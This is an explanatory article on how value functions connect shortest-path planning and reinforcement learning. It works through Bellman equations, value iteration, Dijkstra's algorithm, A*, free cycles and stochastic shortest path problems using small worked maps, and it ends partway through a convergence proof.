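# Value functions in shortest-path planning and reinforcement learning, and what discounting does to goal-reaching

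## What do shortest-path planning and reinforcement learning have in common?

Shortest-path planning finds the route to a goal with the lowest total cost, given a map that lists the cost of every move. A satellite navigation system does this each time a driver types in an address. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error which choices earn the most reward in the long run. The two fields have different vocabularies and mostly different textbooks, but both usually compute a value function, which gives every situation a number that measures the best future available from there. With these numbers, a planner or program can act well by looking only one move ahead. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in the *Introduction* to their 2018 textbook on reinforcement learning, call the central role of value estimation arguably the most important thing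 the field has learned in six decades.

### The drive home

Sutton and Barto explain values with a commute in the chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning*. A driver leaves the office and expects to be home in 30 minutes. Five minutes later she reaches her car, sees that it is raining, and expects the trip to take 35 more minutes. She leaves the highway 20 minutes after leaving the office and expects 15 more. She then gets stuck behind a slow truck, turns into her own street at minute 40, and is home at minute 43.

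In this story, the driver is the agent, who makes the choices. A state is a situation she can be in, including everything that affects the rest of the trip, so it covers the rain and the truck as well as her position. The minutes each leg takes are its cost, written c. Home is the goal. The cost-to-go, written J, is the total future cost from a state. At the highway exit she estimated it at 15 minutes, and it turned out to be 23.

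Sutton and Barto's driver only predicts. Suppose she also has a choice between two roads at the exit (the times here are invented). It takes 2 minutes to get onto the secondary road, 10 more to reach her street if the road is clear, and 3 from there to her door. The main road through town takes 14 minutes to her street, and then the same 3. The two roads are her actions at the exit, and a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state she might be in. Every policy has its own cost-to-go. When no policy is mentioned, J means the cost-to-go under the best one.

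The action value, written Q, is the future cost of taking a given action now and following a given policy afterwards. At the exit, the secondary road has an action value of 2 + 10 + 3 = 15 minutes and the town road has an action value of 14 + 3 = 17 minutes, if she follows the best policy afterwards. The smaller value is the exit's cost-to-go, J = 15, so the secondary road is the better choice.

A state can be something other than a place. In *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control*, Bertsekas (2019) schedules four operations on a machine, A to D, where B must come after A, D must come after C, and every changeover has a setup cost. Each partial schedule is a state, and a complete schedule is a path. After A, C is the better next operation, even though changing to C costs 3 and changing to B costs only 2. Including that changeover and the best way of finishing, the total is 8 through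 C and 11 through B. These totals are action values, which include later costs as well as the immediate one. Working back to the start, Bertsekas gets a total of 13 for beginning with A and 10 for beginning with C, and the best order is C, A, B, D.

One more quantity completes the list. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies a cost or reward. If a trip has the step costs c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on, its discounted cost is

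c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

With γ = 1, this is the total cost. With γ = 0.9, the clear secondary road has a discounted cost of 2 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.81 × 3 = 13.43, but the drive still takes 15 minutes. A discounted cost-to-go is therefore a score for comparing plans, not a travel time.

### The Bellman equation

If the fastest route from Los Angeles to Boston passes through Chicago, then the part from Chicago to Boston must be the fastest route between those two cities. Otherwise, a driver could switch to a faster one at Chicago and shorten the whole trip, because nothing she did on the way there limits her choices afterwards. Bertsekas uses this example to illustrate the principle of optimality. The American mathematician Richard Bellman made this principle the basis of dynamic programming, a method that solves a long chain of decisions by starting at the end and working backward.

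The Bellman equation turns the principle into a condition on J. A state's best cost-to-go equals the smallest sum, over the available actions, of the action's immediate cost and the expected cost-to-go of the next state, with the discount factor applied to the second part:

J(s) = min over a of [ c(s,a) + γ E J(s′) ]

Here s is the current state, a is an action, and s′ is the next state. E is the average over possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. The expression in square brackets is the action value Q(s,a), so the equation can also be written as J(s) = min over a of Q(s,a). J is zero at the goal because no cost accrues after arrival.

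J appears on both sides of this equation, so it has to be solved for. When every move has a certain outcome, planners can do this by working outwards from the goal, as value iteration and Dijkstra's algorithm do. The agent then picks the action that attains the minimum at each state. It can use the same one-step rule with an approximate J, though its decisions may be worse. Replacing the exact J with an approximate one is a central theme of Bertsekas's treatment of reinforcement learning.

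The deterministic planner's version sets γ = 1 and has one certain successor for each action, so the average disappears:

J(s) = min over a of [ c(s,a) + J(s′) ]

The usual reinforcement-learning version keeps γ below 1 and averages over successors. The averaging alone can change a decision. Suppose the truck is on the secondary road on half of all Fridays and adds 8 minutes when it is there. The driver finds out only once she is on that road, with 13 minutes to go if it is clear and 21 if it is not. The action value of the secondary road is now 2 + ½ × 13 + ½ × 21 = 19 minutes, so the town road is the better choice at 17. The two roads would have equal action values if the truck were there one Friday in four.

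### The habits of the two fields

Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, describe planning and reinforcement learning as two sets of conventions built on the same recursion. The main ones are these:

| | Shortest-path planning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the moves | Known in advance | Unknown; the agent has to try actions |
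| Outcome of a move | Certain | Random |
| End of the task | At a goal | Often none |
| What the agent optimises | Smallest cost | Largest reward |
| How the future adds up | Total | Discounted sum |

A model here is anything that predicts the next state and the cost of an action. A planner with a model can work out what would happen in states the agent has never visited, while a learner without one has to visit them. Sutton and Barto give the example of playing tic-tac-toe against an imperfect opponent. Dynamic programming can compute the best play, but it needs the probability of each of the opponent's moves in every position, and these are unknown. A learning program instead plays many games, and after each move it shifts its estimate of the chance of winning from the earlier position towards its estimate for the later one. Bertsekas's dictionary of the two vocabularies defines "planning"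 as solving a dynamic-programming problem with a known mathematical model, and "learning" as solving it without an explicit one.

If an agent incurs a cost at every step and never stops, the total grows without limit, and every policy looks infinitely bad. Reinforcement learning usually solves this by discounting future costs. Planners seldom need discounting because costs stop accumulating at the goal. Georgiev and colleagues model this with a termination action that has zero cost and keeps the agent at the goal forever, so the infinite sum of costs is finite for any policy that reaches the goal.

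These are only conventions, and both fields have exceptions. The drive-home example comes from a reinforcement-learning textbook, but it ends at a goal and uses γ = 1. *The Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Guillot and Stauffer, 2017) lists planning tasks in which moves have random outcomes, such as steering a flexible needle through human tissue and guiding a swimming micro-robot through turbulent water.

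### Cost and reward

Mathematically, the choice between cost and reward is the least important of these differences, because a cost can be written as a negative reward. If the driver receives a reward of −1 for each minute on the road, the secondary road on a clear day earns −15 and the town road earns −17, so the shorter drive has the larger reward. Sutton and Barto make the same conversion in a footnote to the commute example, where they say that the rewards would be the negatives of the elapsed times if the object were to minimise travel time.

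Georgiev and colleagues prove the general statement as their Proposition 2. Let h be the sequence of step costs that a policy produces, and let L be the rule that turns such a sequence into a single score. If L is linear, then L(−h) = −L(h). Suppose the policy with costs h* has the lowest score, so that L(h*) ≤ L(h) for every alternative h. Multiplying by −1 gives L(−h*) ≥ L(−h), so the same policy has the highest score when rewards are negated costs. The same steps in reverse prove the converse. The result holds for the total, the discounted sum and the long-run average per step, and for the expected values of all three when moves are random.

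If a score is linear in the step costs, negating the costs turns minimising it into maximising it. This can fail for a nonlinear score, such as one that sums the squares of the step costs to penalise long single legs. Squaring removes the minus sign, so negating the costs leaves the score unchanged, and an agent that maximised it would pick the worst route available. None of the standard criteria has this problem.

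The equivalence also holds only when the rewards are negated costs. A designer who gives a reward of 1 for arriving home and 0 for everything else has set a different task from minimising travel time, because without discounting a driver who gets home at midnight earns the same total as one who gets home at half past six. Georgiev and colleagues complain that talk of reward encourages people to invent numbers that coax a robot into the behaviour they want. They would rather start from what they call truecost, a cost that corresponds directly to something physical, such as time or energy, or to money in a business. That is sensible advice about choosing the numbers, and it applies equally to costs and negated costs, since the choice between minimising one and maximising the other is only notation.

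### A common origin

Both fields descend from the dynamic programming that Bellman developed in the 1950s. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley defined stochastic games, in which two players' moves influence the next state. His central condition, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics describes it in *Stochastic game*, is that every step has some chance of ending the game, whatever the players choose. Play therefore stops with probability 1, and the expected payoffs are finite. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* later took up the case in which play never stops. If one of the two players has no influence, such a game becomes a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which a single agent acts and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

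Guillot and Stauffer trace the stochastic shortest path problem, the random version of the shortest-path problem, to a 1962 paper by Eaton and Zadeh on pursuit and evasion. They credit Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis with the first thorough study. Sladký (1968), in *O Eatonově-Zadehově metodě*, gives the general form of Eaton and Zadeh's problem, which is to steer a randomly moving system from a known state to a given final state at the least expected cost. Eaton and Zadeh proposed solving it with an iterative method from dynamic programming. Guillot and Stauffer count discounted problems as special cases of the stochastic shortest path problem.

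Christopher Watkins connected reinforcement learning to dynamic programming while he was at Philips Research Labs in England. He had read a 1983 paper by Barto, Sutton and Anderson on learning to balance a pole, and he wanted a theory that explained why their algorithm worked. Watkins recalls in *Turing Award 2025* that the company's small, slightly outdated library had Bellman and Dreyfus's *Applied Dynamic Programming* (1962). Its methods assume that the whole decision process is known. Watkins asked what an agent could learn if it was inside the process, did not know its structure, and saw one state at a time. His answer was Q-learning, a way of estimating action values from experience alone. He submitted the thesis containing it, which also introduced the letter Q for action values, in May 1989.

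Planning and reinforcement learning share the same equation, and the sign in front of the costs is only a convention. Other differences between them can change what the agent does, and discounting is one of these. If the truck is on the secondary road one Friday in three, the driver minimizes total cost by going through town, which takes 17 minutes against an average of 17.7 on the secondary road. With γ = 0.9, the discounted costs are 16.7 for the town road and 15.8 for the secondary road, so she should take the secondary road. Its minutes are spread over more moves, and discounting gives the later ones less weight.

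## How does a value function solve a shortest-path problem when every move is certain?

We can solve the planner's version of the Bellman equation, J(s) = min over a of [ c(s,a) + J(s′) ], by hand on a small map. The map below has three states (A, B and C), a goal (G) and six one-way roads.

| From | Roads and their costs |
|---|---|
| A | to G: 10; to B: 2 |
| B | to G: 5; to C: 1 |
| C | to G: 2; to A: 1 |

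### Sweeping the map

The planner starts with J = 0 at G and J = ∞ everywhere else, because it has not found any routes yet. It then updates each state's value from the values of its successors. Each update is called a backup, and value iteration repeats these backups over all the states until the values stop changing.

In the first sweep, G is the only successor with a finite value, so the values of A, B and C become the costs of their direct roads to G, which are 10, 5 and 2. In the second sweep, the route through B lowers A's value to min(10 + 0, 2 + 5) = 7, and the route through C lowers B's value to min(5 + 0, 1 + 2) = 3. C's value stays at 2 because the route through A would cost 1 + 10 = 11. Each backup uses values from the previous sweep, so B's improvement doesn't affect A's value until the third sweep.

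| Sweep | J(A) | J(B) | J(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The fourth sweep changes nothing, so these values satisfy the Bellman equation. At A, the agent compares 10 + 0 with 2 + 3 and goes to B. At B, it compares 5 + 0 with 1 + 2 and goes to C. At C, it compares 2 + 0 with 1 + 5 and goes to G. The route A, B, C, G totals 5, half the total for the direct road.

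The values cover every state, including those off the chosen route. Hatch and Boots (2021), in *The Value of Planning for Infinite-Horizon Model Predictive Control*, use this in robotics, where a planner commonly computes one path and a controller tries to follow it. If something pushes the robot off the path, the planner may have to run again. But a planner that searches backwards from the goal has already computed a cost-to-go for a whole tree of states. Hatch and Boots's controller simulates many short action sequences and scores each by adding the cost of its steps, the cost of the lowest-cost connection from its end point to the tree, and the cost-to-go from there. After a push, the robot joins the tree at a different point without a new plan. It has to stay fairly close to the tree, because a sequence that ends too far from every point on it gets an infinite score.

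### Why the sweeps come to an end

After k sweeps, J(s) is the cost of the cheapest route from s to the goal that uses at most k roads. This holds at the start, when k is 0 and only G has a route. Each backup combines every road out of s with the cheapest route already found from the end of that road, so each sweep allows one more road. After two sweeps, J(A) is 7, the cost of the route A, B, G. The cheaper route through C has three roads, so it is found on the third sweep.

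If a route visits a state twice, it contains a cycle, and if no cycle has negative cost, the planner can remove it without increasing the route's cost. Some lowest-cost route therefore visits each state at most once, and with n states it has at most n − 1 roads. So n − 1 sweeps are always enough. The map has four states, counting G, and its values take all three sweeps to settle. The fourth sweep only confirms that they have stopped changing.

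This procedure is known as the Bellman–Ford algorithm. In textbooks it usually runs outwards from a starting point, but working back from the goal is the same calculation with every road reversed. Bellman treated the problem in *On a routing problem* (1956), a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. According to RAND's summary, the report considers a set of cities with a road between every two, where travel times are not proportional to distance because roads and traffic vary. Bellman's iterative method finishes within a number of steps known in advance.

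Individual roads may have negative costs, as they would for an electric car that recharges on the way downhill, but a cycle with a negative total cost can leave the problem with no cheapest route. Suppose the road from C to A costs −4, so that a lap from A through B and C back to A costs 2 + 1 − 4 = −1. The first three sweeps give the same values as before, but the fourth lowers J(C) from 2 to 1, the cost of going round through A and B before leaving for G. Each further lap lowers the cost by another 1. A change in the nth sweep therefore shows that there is a negative cycle.

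### Settling each state once

Much of the work in these sweeps is wasted, because the planner computed 10 and then 7 for A and later replaced both. If it had backed up C first, then B, then A, and used each new value immediately, a single pass would have given 2 for C, 1 + 2 = 3 for B, and 2 + 3 = 5 for A. Dijkstra's algorithm finds this order as it runs.

The planner first settles G at 0. Every other state gets a provisional value, the lowest cost of taking one road into a settled state and continuing from there. These values start at 10 for A, 5 for B and 2 for C. The planner settles the state with the smallest provisional value, C, and then backs up the states with roads into C, which lowers B to 3. It settles B next, which lowers A to 5, and settles A last. It looks at each of the six roads at most once, while four sweeps look at each road four times.

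The planner never has to revise a settled value. To see why, suppose that all the values settled so far are correct, and let s be the unsettled state with the smallest provisional value, d. Take any route from s to the goal G. Since G is settled, the route has a first move from an unsettled state u to a settled state v. From u onwards, the route costs at least c(u,v) + J(v), which is at least the provisional value of u, and therefore at least d. The stretch from s to u costs at least 0, because no road has a negative cost. Every route from s therefore costs at least d, and one route costs exactly d, so J(s) = d.

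The argument fails when a cost is negative, even if there is no negative cycle. If the road from A to G costs 4, the road from C to A costs −3 and the other costs stay the same, Dijkstra's algorithm still settles C first, at 2, although going through A costs only −3 + 4 = 1. The sweeps end at the correct values, J(A) = 4, J(B) = 2 and J(C) = 1.

The argument also requires each move to have a certain outcome. A road leads to one state, so it can be scored once that state is settled. If an action could lead to either of two states, its value would be an average over both, and one of them might still be unsettled. States therefore can't, in general, be settled in this order when moves have random outcomes.

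In *A Note on Two Problems in Connexion with Graphs* (1959), Dijkstra searched forwards from the starting point and stopped on reaching the destination. He preferred this to Ford's method partly because a computer had to store the data for fewer than n roads at a time, where n is the number of places, instead of for all the roads. The amount of work also seemed to him "considerably less".

Georgiev and colleagues, who describe Dijkstra's algorithm as an efficient version of value iteration, timed both on small grids. On one grid, Dijkstra's algorithm took an average of 0.0025 seconds over 100 runs, while value iteration with simultaneous updates took 0.056. Updating states one at a time reduced that only to 0.049. These times include exploring the grid to build the map, so the gap in planning time alone may be even larger. Value iteration, however, extends more easily to random moves and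 to learning.

### Steering the search with an estimate

Dijkstra's algorithm doesn't take into account where the goal is. A search from Los Angeles to Boston would settle Seattle long before Boston, because Seattle is closer to Los Angeles. The A* algorithm avoids much of this unnecessary search by using an estimate, h(s), of the cost-to-go from each state s. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael introduced A* at the Stanford Research Institute in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (1968). Their standard example of an estimate is the airline distance to the destination, which is never longer than the distance by road.

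A* searches forwards from the start. Let g(s) be the cost of the cheapest route found so far from the start to s, and let h(s) be an estimate of the remaining cost from s to the goal. Dijkstra's algorithm next takes the state with the smallest g(s), while A* takes the one with the smallest g(s) + h(s), the estimated cost of a whole trip through s.

A* is in fact Dijkstra's algorithm on a map with different costs. Replace the cost of each road from s to s′ by

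c + h(s′) − h(s)

A road that leads closer to the goal, according to h, now has a lower cost, and a road that leads away from it has a higher one. When we add up the new costs along a route from the start, s₀, to the goal, G, every state in between contributes +h when the route arrives and −h when it leaves, and these cancel. The new total is the old total plus h(G) − h(s₀). This difference is the same for every route from s₀ to G, so the same route still has the lowest cost. (With a discount factor γ, h(s′) would have to be multiplied by γ for the terms to cancel.) By the same cancellation, the new cost of getting from the start to s is g(s) + h(s) − h(s₀). Since h(s₀) is a constant, taking the state with the smallest new cost means taking the one with the smallest g(s) + h(s).

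In this example, the start is A on the map above, and the estimates are 4 for A, 3 for B, 2 for C and 0 for G.

| Route | Old cost | New cost |
|---|---|---|
| A, G | 10 | 6 |
| A, B, G | 7 | 3 |
| A, B, C, G | 5 | 1 |

The cost of every route has fallen by 4, which is h(A). A side road shows how this helps the search. It joins A to a new state, D, at a cost of 1 each way, and D has no other road out. Dijkstra's algorithm, starting from A, settles D right after A because no other state is as close. With an estimate of 5 for D, A* gives it a score of 1 + 5 = 6. The goal has a score of 5 when the search reaches it, so A* finishes without settling D.

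Dijkstra's algorithm needs costs that are not negative, and on the new map this means

h(s) ≤ c + h(s′) for every road from s to s′

Hart, Nilsson and Raphael call this the consistency assumption. It is the Bellman equation with an inequality in place of the equals sign. If h(G) = 0, adding up the inequality along the cheapest route from s gives h(s) ≤ J(s), so the estimate never exceeds the true cost-to-go. Airline distance is consistent because flying from s to the destination by way of s′ is never shorter than flying direct, and driving from s to s′ is never shorter than flying.

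An estimate can stay below the true cost without being consistent. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael give the example of a program that numbers cities as it discovers them, and uses the airline distance for odd-numbered cities and an estimate of 1 for even-numbered ones. The starting city has an estimate of 8, and a city 6 units away has an estimate of 1, so the new cost of the road between them is 6 + 1 − 8 = −1. The search then wrongly pursues the even-numbered city first. A* can still find the cheapest route with estimates like these, but it may have to reopen states it had already dealt with, which it never has to do with a consistent estimate.

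The best possible estimate is J itself. The new cost of a road is then c + J(s′) − J(s), which is the action value minus the best available value, or how much the agent loses by taking that road. In the worked example, the roads from A to B, B to C and C to G all cost 0, and the direct road from A costs 5. Goldberg and Harrelson (2003) point out in *Computing the Shortest Path* that a search with exact estimates examines only states on lowest-cost routes. A planner that had J would not need to search, so the practical question is how to approximate J with little computation.

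Goldberg and Harrelson compute exact costs to a few landmarks in advance, in effect reusing a value function for one goal to speed up the search for a route to another. If L(s) is the cost-to-go from s to a landmark, then L(s) − L(G) is a consistent estimate of the cost-to-go from s to G. It never exceeds the true cost because a route to the landmark through G cannot have a lower cost than the best route there. The same inequality lets a learner join two paths at a midpoint. Their example is a drive from Mountain View in California to a ski resort near Lake Tahoe, with a landmark in New York. The best routes to the resort and to New York share a long stretch of highway, where every road has a new cost of 0, so the search runs straight along it. On a road network of 3 million points, their best method typically examines about 10,000 points to find a route of 1,000 points.

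A more accurate estimate can also take more time to compute than it saves in the search. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael suggest replacing the airline distance √(x² + y²) with (x + y)/2, which is easier to calculate and never larger, though the search then examines a few extra cities. They also consider x + y, which is often closer to the real driving distance. Because x + y can exceed that distance, the search usually, but not always, finds the shortest route.

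### Free cycles

So far, solving the Bellman equation and finding the cheapest route to the goal have been the same thing. They come apart when an agent can go round in circles for nothing. Suppose leaving for the goal costs 1 and staying put costs 0. The Bellman equation for this one state is

J = min(J, 1)

Every J up to 1 satisfies it, including 1, 0.3, 0 and −50. MIT OpenCourseWare's *6.231 Dynamic Programming Lecture 17* (2015) gives the same example with a general cost b for leaving, where every J up to b is a solution.

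Two of these solutions are the total costs of particular policies. Staying forever has the lowest total cost, 0, but never reaches the goal. Among policies that do reach the goal, the lowest cost is 1, which is also the largest solution. According to *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2017), when every move is certain, the lowest cost among goal-reaching policies is always the largest solution within the class of functions that the paper studies.

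The solution that value iteration reaches depends on its starting value. Bertsekas and Yu (2013) work through the cases in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*. Any starting value above 1 becomes 1 at the first backup and stays there. A starting value of 1 or below never changes, so a planner that starts at 0.3 stays at 0.3. Starting from infinity is therefore the safe choice for someone who wants to reach the goal.

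An agent with the correct values may still behave wrongly. With J = 1, staying has an action value of 0 + 1 and leaving has an action value of 1 + 0, so an agent that always breaks the tie by staying never leaves. Ties can also trap the agent on the map of A, B and C. If the roads from A to B, B to C and C to A are all free, sweeps from infinity end with the correct cost-to-go of 2 at every state. But at C, the road to G and the road back to A are tied at 2, so the agent may keep circling. Dijkstra's algorithm can avoid this if the planner records the road that gave each state its settled value. The agent can then follow the recorded roads to G, because each one leads to a state that was settled earlier.

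Giving the cycle a positive cost makes the solution unique. If staying costs 0.1, the equation becomes J = min(0.1 + J, 1), and only J = 1 satisfies it. Value iteration now reaches this solution from any starting value. Starting from infinity, it takes one backup. Starting from 0, the value rises by 0.1 per backup, so it takes ten backups, or a thousand if staying costs 0.001.

This holds on any map where every state has a route to the goal and every cycle has a positive cost. *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* calls the second requirement the positive cycle condition and generalises it to random moves, where zero-cost cycles cause further problems. To prove the result when every move is certain, let J be any finite solution and follow the minimising actions from a state s. At each step, J(s) = c + J(s′). If the agent returned to a state, adding these equations around the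 loop would cancel the J terms and give the loop a total cost of 0, which the condition rules out. So the agent reaches the goal, and J(s) is the cost of its route. No other route has a lower cost, because J(s) ≤ c + J(s′) for every road, and adding these inequalities along any route to the goal shows that J(s) is at most the cost of that route. Any two finite solutions are therefore the same.

The simplest way to meet the condition is to require a minimum positive cost for every move, as Hart, Nilsson and Raphael do for A*. *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (2022) usually makes the same assumption, and suggests adding a small amount ε to any cost that is 0. If ε is too large, this can change which route is best. For example, a route that costs 5 and includes three free roads would cost 5 + 3ε, making it worse than a route costing 5.1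 once ε exceeded about 0.033. The paper therefore studies what happens as ε shrinks towards 0.

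## What changes when moves have random outcomes?

A robot's wheels can slip, and a driver who tries to change lanes may not find a gap. In a stochastic shortest path problem, each action has a cost and leads to one of several possible next states with known probabilities. The agent aims to reach the goal at the smallest expected total cost, and costs stop after it arrives.

Eaton and Zadeh studied a pursuit problem in which the target moves randomly. They treated the positions of the pursuer and the target together as one state, so that catching the target became a fixed goal. Later writers called problems of this kind first passage problems or transient programming. The current name comes from Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis's 1991 paper, *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*.

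### One slippery road

Take the map of A, B, C and G again, and change one road. The move from B towards C still costs 1, but it now lands in C with probability 0.8 and in A with probability 0.2. J(C) is still 2, the cost of the road to G. If the agent goes from A to B and from B towards C, the other two values satisfy

J(B) = 1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × J(A)

J(A) = 2 + J(B)

Putting the second equation into the first gives J(B) = 3 + 0.2 × J(B), so J(B) = 3.75 and J(A) = 5.75. These values were 3 and 5 when every move was certain. The direct roads to G still cost more, at 5 from B and 10 from A, so the new values solve the full Bellman equation.

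We can check the result by counting attempts. A successful attempt costs 1 to reach C and 2 more to reach G. A failed one costs 1 to land in A and 2 more to return to B. Each attempt therefore costs 3, and the agent needs 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts on average, so the expected cost is 3.75. With a slip probability of p, the expected cost is 3/(1 − p), which exceeds 5 when p exceeds 0.4. The direct road from B is then better, but a planner that assumed every move was certain (as some learned value functions in effect do) would still head for C.

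When outcomes were certain, the planner could return the route A, B, C, G. Now the agent may travel A, B, A, B, C, G, or return to A several times, so no single list of roads covers every case. A policy covers them all by giving a move for each state: from A go to B, from B go towards C, and from C go to G. The policy can ignore how often the agent has already slipped, because the money spent on earlier attempts is gone and the road ahead is the same. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2014) gives the general result that some optimal policy depends only on the current state, and that a planner can find one in polynomial time.

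This policy is best on average, but that is not always what a traveller wants. Heading for C from B costs 3 with probability 0.8 and 6 or more with probability 0.2, while the direct road always costs 5. A traveller with a budget of exactly 5 should take the direct road. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* treats maximising the chance of staying within a budget as a separate problem, and recommends this objective for risk-averse agents.

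### Sweeps that never finish

Value iteration still works on the slippery map, but it no longer stops.

| Sweep | J(A) | J(B) | J(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 4.6 | 2 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.92 | 2 |
| 5 | 5.92 | 3.8 | 2 |
| Limit | 5.75 | 3.75 | 2 |

When moves were deterministic, the sweeps ended once they had allowed for the longest route worth taking. With random outcomes, a trip can include any number of slips, so its length has no limit. Each further pair of sweeps accounts for one more slip, so the error falls by a factor of five every two sweeps but never reaches zero.

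The agent's choices become correct much earlier than its values. After the first sweep, the agent at B compares 5 for the direct road with 1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.6 for the move towards C, and already chooses correctly. Policy iteration uses this by computing the exact cost-to-go of one policy, switching each state to the action that looks best under those values, and repeating. If it starts with the three direct roads, it gets the values 10, 5 and 2, and switches A to the road to B and B to the move towards C. Solving the two equations above then gives 5.75 and 3.75, and the choices stop changing. However, each round requires solving a system of equations with one unknown per state.

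### Why Dijkstra's order fails

Dijkstra's algorithm scores a road once the state it leads to is settled. The natural extension to random moves, scoring an action once all its possible next states are settled, can give wrong values. On the slippery map, the planner settles C at 2. It can't yet score B's move towards C, because that move might land in A, which isn't settled. So it settles B at 5 by the direct road and then A at 7, and both values are 1.25 too high. If it instead scores the move using A's provisional value of 10, B gets 4.6 and A gets 6.6, which are still too high.

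The planner can't settle either A or B before the other, because B's value depends on A's, which is larger and itself depends on B's. In the 2001 edition of his dynamic programming textbook, Bertsekas gave a condition that rules this out. An optimal policy is consistently improving if every state it might lead to next has a strictly lower cost-to-go than the current one. When such a policy exists, the extended Dijkstra's algorithm is correct. For example, if the slip from B landed in G instead of A, J(B) would be 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6. Both possible next states would then have values lower than B's, and the planner could settle C, B and A in that order.

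An example in Vladimirsky (2007), *Label-setting methods for Multimode Stochastic Shortest Path problems on graphs*, shows why the word "strictly" matters. There are two states with one action each. The action costs C and leads to the goal or to the other state with equal probability. By symmetry both states have the same value u, and u = C + ½u gives u = 2C. The extended algorithm can't compute either state's value without the other's, so it leaves both at infinity.

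Bertsekas calls the condition restrictive in *Robust Shortest Path Planning and Semicontractive Dynamic Programming* (2016). It is also awkward to use, because checking it requires the values that the algorithm is supposed to compute. Sometimes the structure of the problem shows in advance that a single pass will work. In Vladimirsky's example, a person divides her attention between two activities and reaches one milestone, in either activity, in each time unit. The milestone counts only go up, so no policy can return to an earlier state, and a single pass backwards from the end gives every value, whatever the costs are. If a distraction can send her back to the start, the states no longer have a fixed order.

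*Monotone Causality in Opportunistically Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Gaspard and Vladimirsky, 2023) derives conditions on the costs alone, which a planner can check before solving the problem. They apply when the agent can reach any possible next state with certainty, but a move with a random outcome may have a lower expected cost. For example, a self-driving car can force its way into the next lane or make a less urgent attempt that may fail. The slippery map is outside this class because no move from B is certain to reach C.

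### Correcting the costs instead

Another way to keep Dijkstra's algorithm is to change the map. If we give the road from B to C on the slippery map a cost of 1.75 and treat it as if it never slips, Dijkstra's algorithm settles C at 2, B at 3.75 and A at 5.75, which are the right values.

The 1.75 is the move's action value, 3.75, minus the cost-to-go of its intended destination, 2. Arief, Akarma and Irfan (2026), in *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation*, call this the reduced cost. It is the original cost of 1 plus 0.75 for the risk of landing somewhere worse. They argue that Dijkstra's algorithm is exact with these reduced costs when none is negative. This condition is weaker than Bertsekas's, because it allows a slip to lead to a state with a higher cost-to-go as long as the intended move makes progress.

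Their proof also requires that no cycle has a total reduced cost of zero. Vladimirsky's example with C = 1 violates this requirement if each state's intended target is the other state and each state also has a direct road to the goal at a cost of 10. The true values are still 2, so the reduced cost of moving between the two states is 2 − 2 = 0. Dijkstra's algorithm then returns 10 instead of 2, because the exits from this zero-cost cycle cost 10.

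The more obvious objection is that working out 1.75 requires already knowing the answer. Arief and colleagues start with a guess at the values, work out the corrected costs from it, run Dijkstra's algorithm, and use its output as the next guess. If the first guess is the values for moves with certain outcomes, and we leave out the damping that their method adds, the first three rounds give 3.6, 3.72 and 3.744 for B. Each round cuts the error by a factor of five and carries information across the whole map, while a sweep of value iteration carries it one step.

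Arief and colleagues tested the idea on simulated warehouse floors where a robot sometimes slipped sideways. With a slip probability of only 5%, the classical condition held at 47.3% of states. The reduced costs stayed nonnegative everywhere up to a slip probability of 30%, and Dijkstra's algorithm with those costs was exact at every level they tried, up to 45%. With uncorrected costs, Dijkstra's algorithm lost up to 7.1%. In a separate test, the robot also had to learn the cost of crossing each part of the floor. The iterated method did as well as value iteration given the true slip probabilities while doing 10.9 times less planning work, and the advantage grew on larger maps.

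The method did less well on a task where a drone had to avoid a randomly wandering ground agent. Some reduced costs were negative there, and replacing them with zero led to a policy 5.8% worse than the best one. Slips are a mild kind of randomness, since the robot usually ends up close to where it was going. The drone result suggests that the method depends on the randomness being mild.

### The 1991 theorem

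Value iteration needs no special order, but it does need a guarantee that it converges to the right values. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis's theorem provides one, using a distinction between proper and improper policies. A proper policy reaches the goal with probability one from every state, and any other policy is improper. On the slippery map, "A to B, B towards C, C to G" is proper even though the agent may slip any number of times, because the chance of slipping k times in a row is 0.2ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows.

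The theorem assumes a finite number of states, and either a finite number of actions or a continuity condition that does the same job. It then makes two substantive assumptions:

- at least one proper policy exists;
- every improper policy has infinite expected cost from at least one state.

It follows that the Bellman equation has exactly one solution with J = 0 at the goal, which is the optimal cost-to-go, and that value iteration converges to it from any starting values. A policy is then optimal exactly when it picks a minimising action at every state, and at least one optimal policy is proper.

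The slippery map has two actions at each of three states, so it has eight policies. Only one is improper, which goes from A to B, from B towards C and from C back to A. It incurs a cost of at least 1 per step forever, so its total cost is infinite and the theorem applies. The same reasoning covers any problem where every step has at least some fixed positive cost, provided a proper policy exists. States with no route to the goal would violate the first assumption.

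When moves are deterministic, both assumptions become familiar conditions on graphs. A policy picks one road out of each state, and it is proper if following those roads always leads to the goal. A proper policy therefore exists exactly when every state has a path to the goal. Under an improper policy, the agent starting from some state ends up repeating a cycle, and the cost is infinite exactly when the cycle's total cost is positive, so the second assumption is the positive cycle condition. Individual costs may still be negative, whereas earlier theory required costs to be all nonnegative or all nonpositive.

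The proof that the solution is unique also resembles the one for graphs. Let J be any solution, and let the agent follow its minimising actions for k steps. Then

J(s) = expected cost of the first k steps + expected J of the state reached

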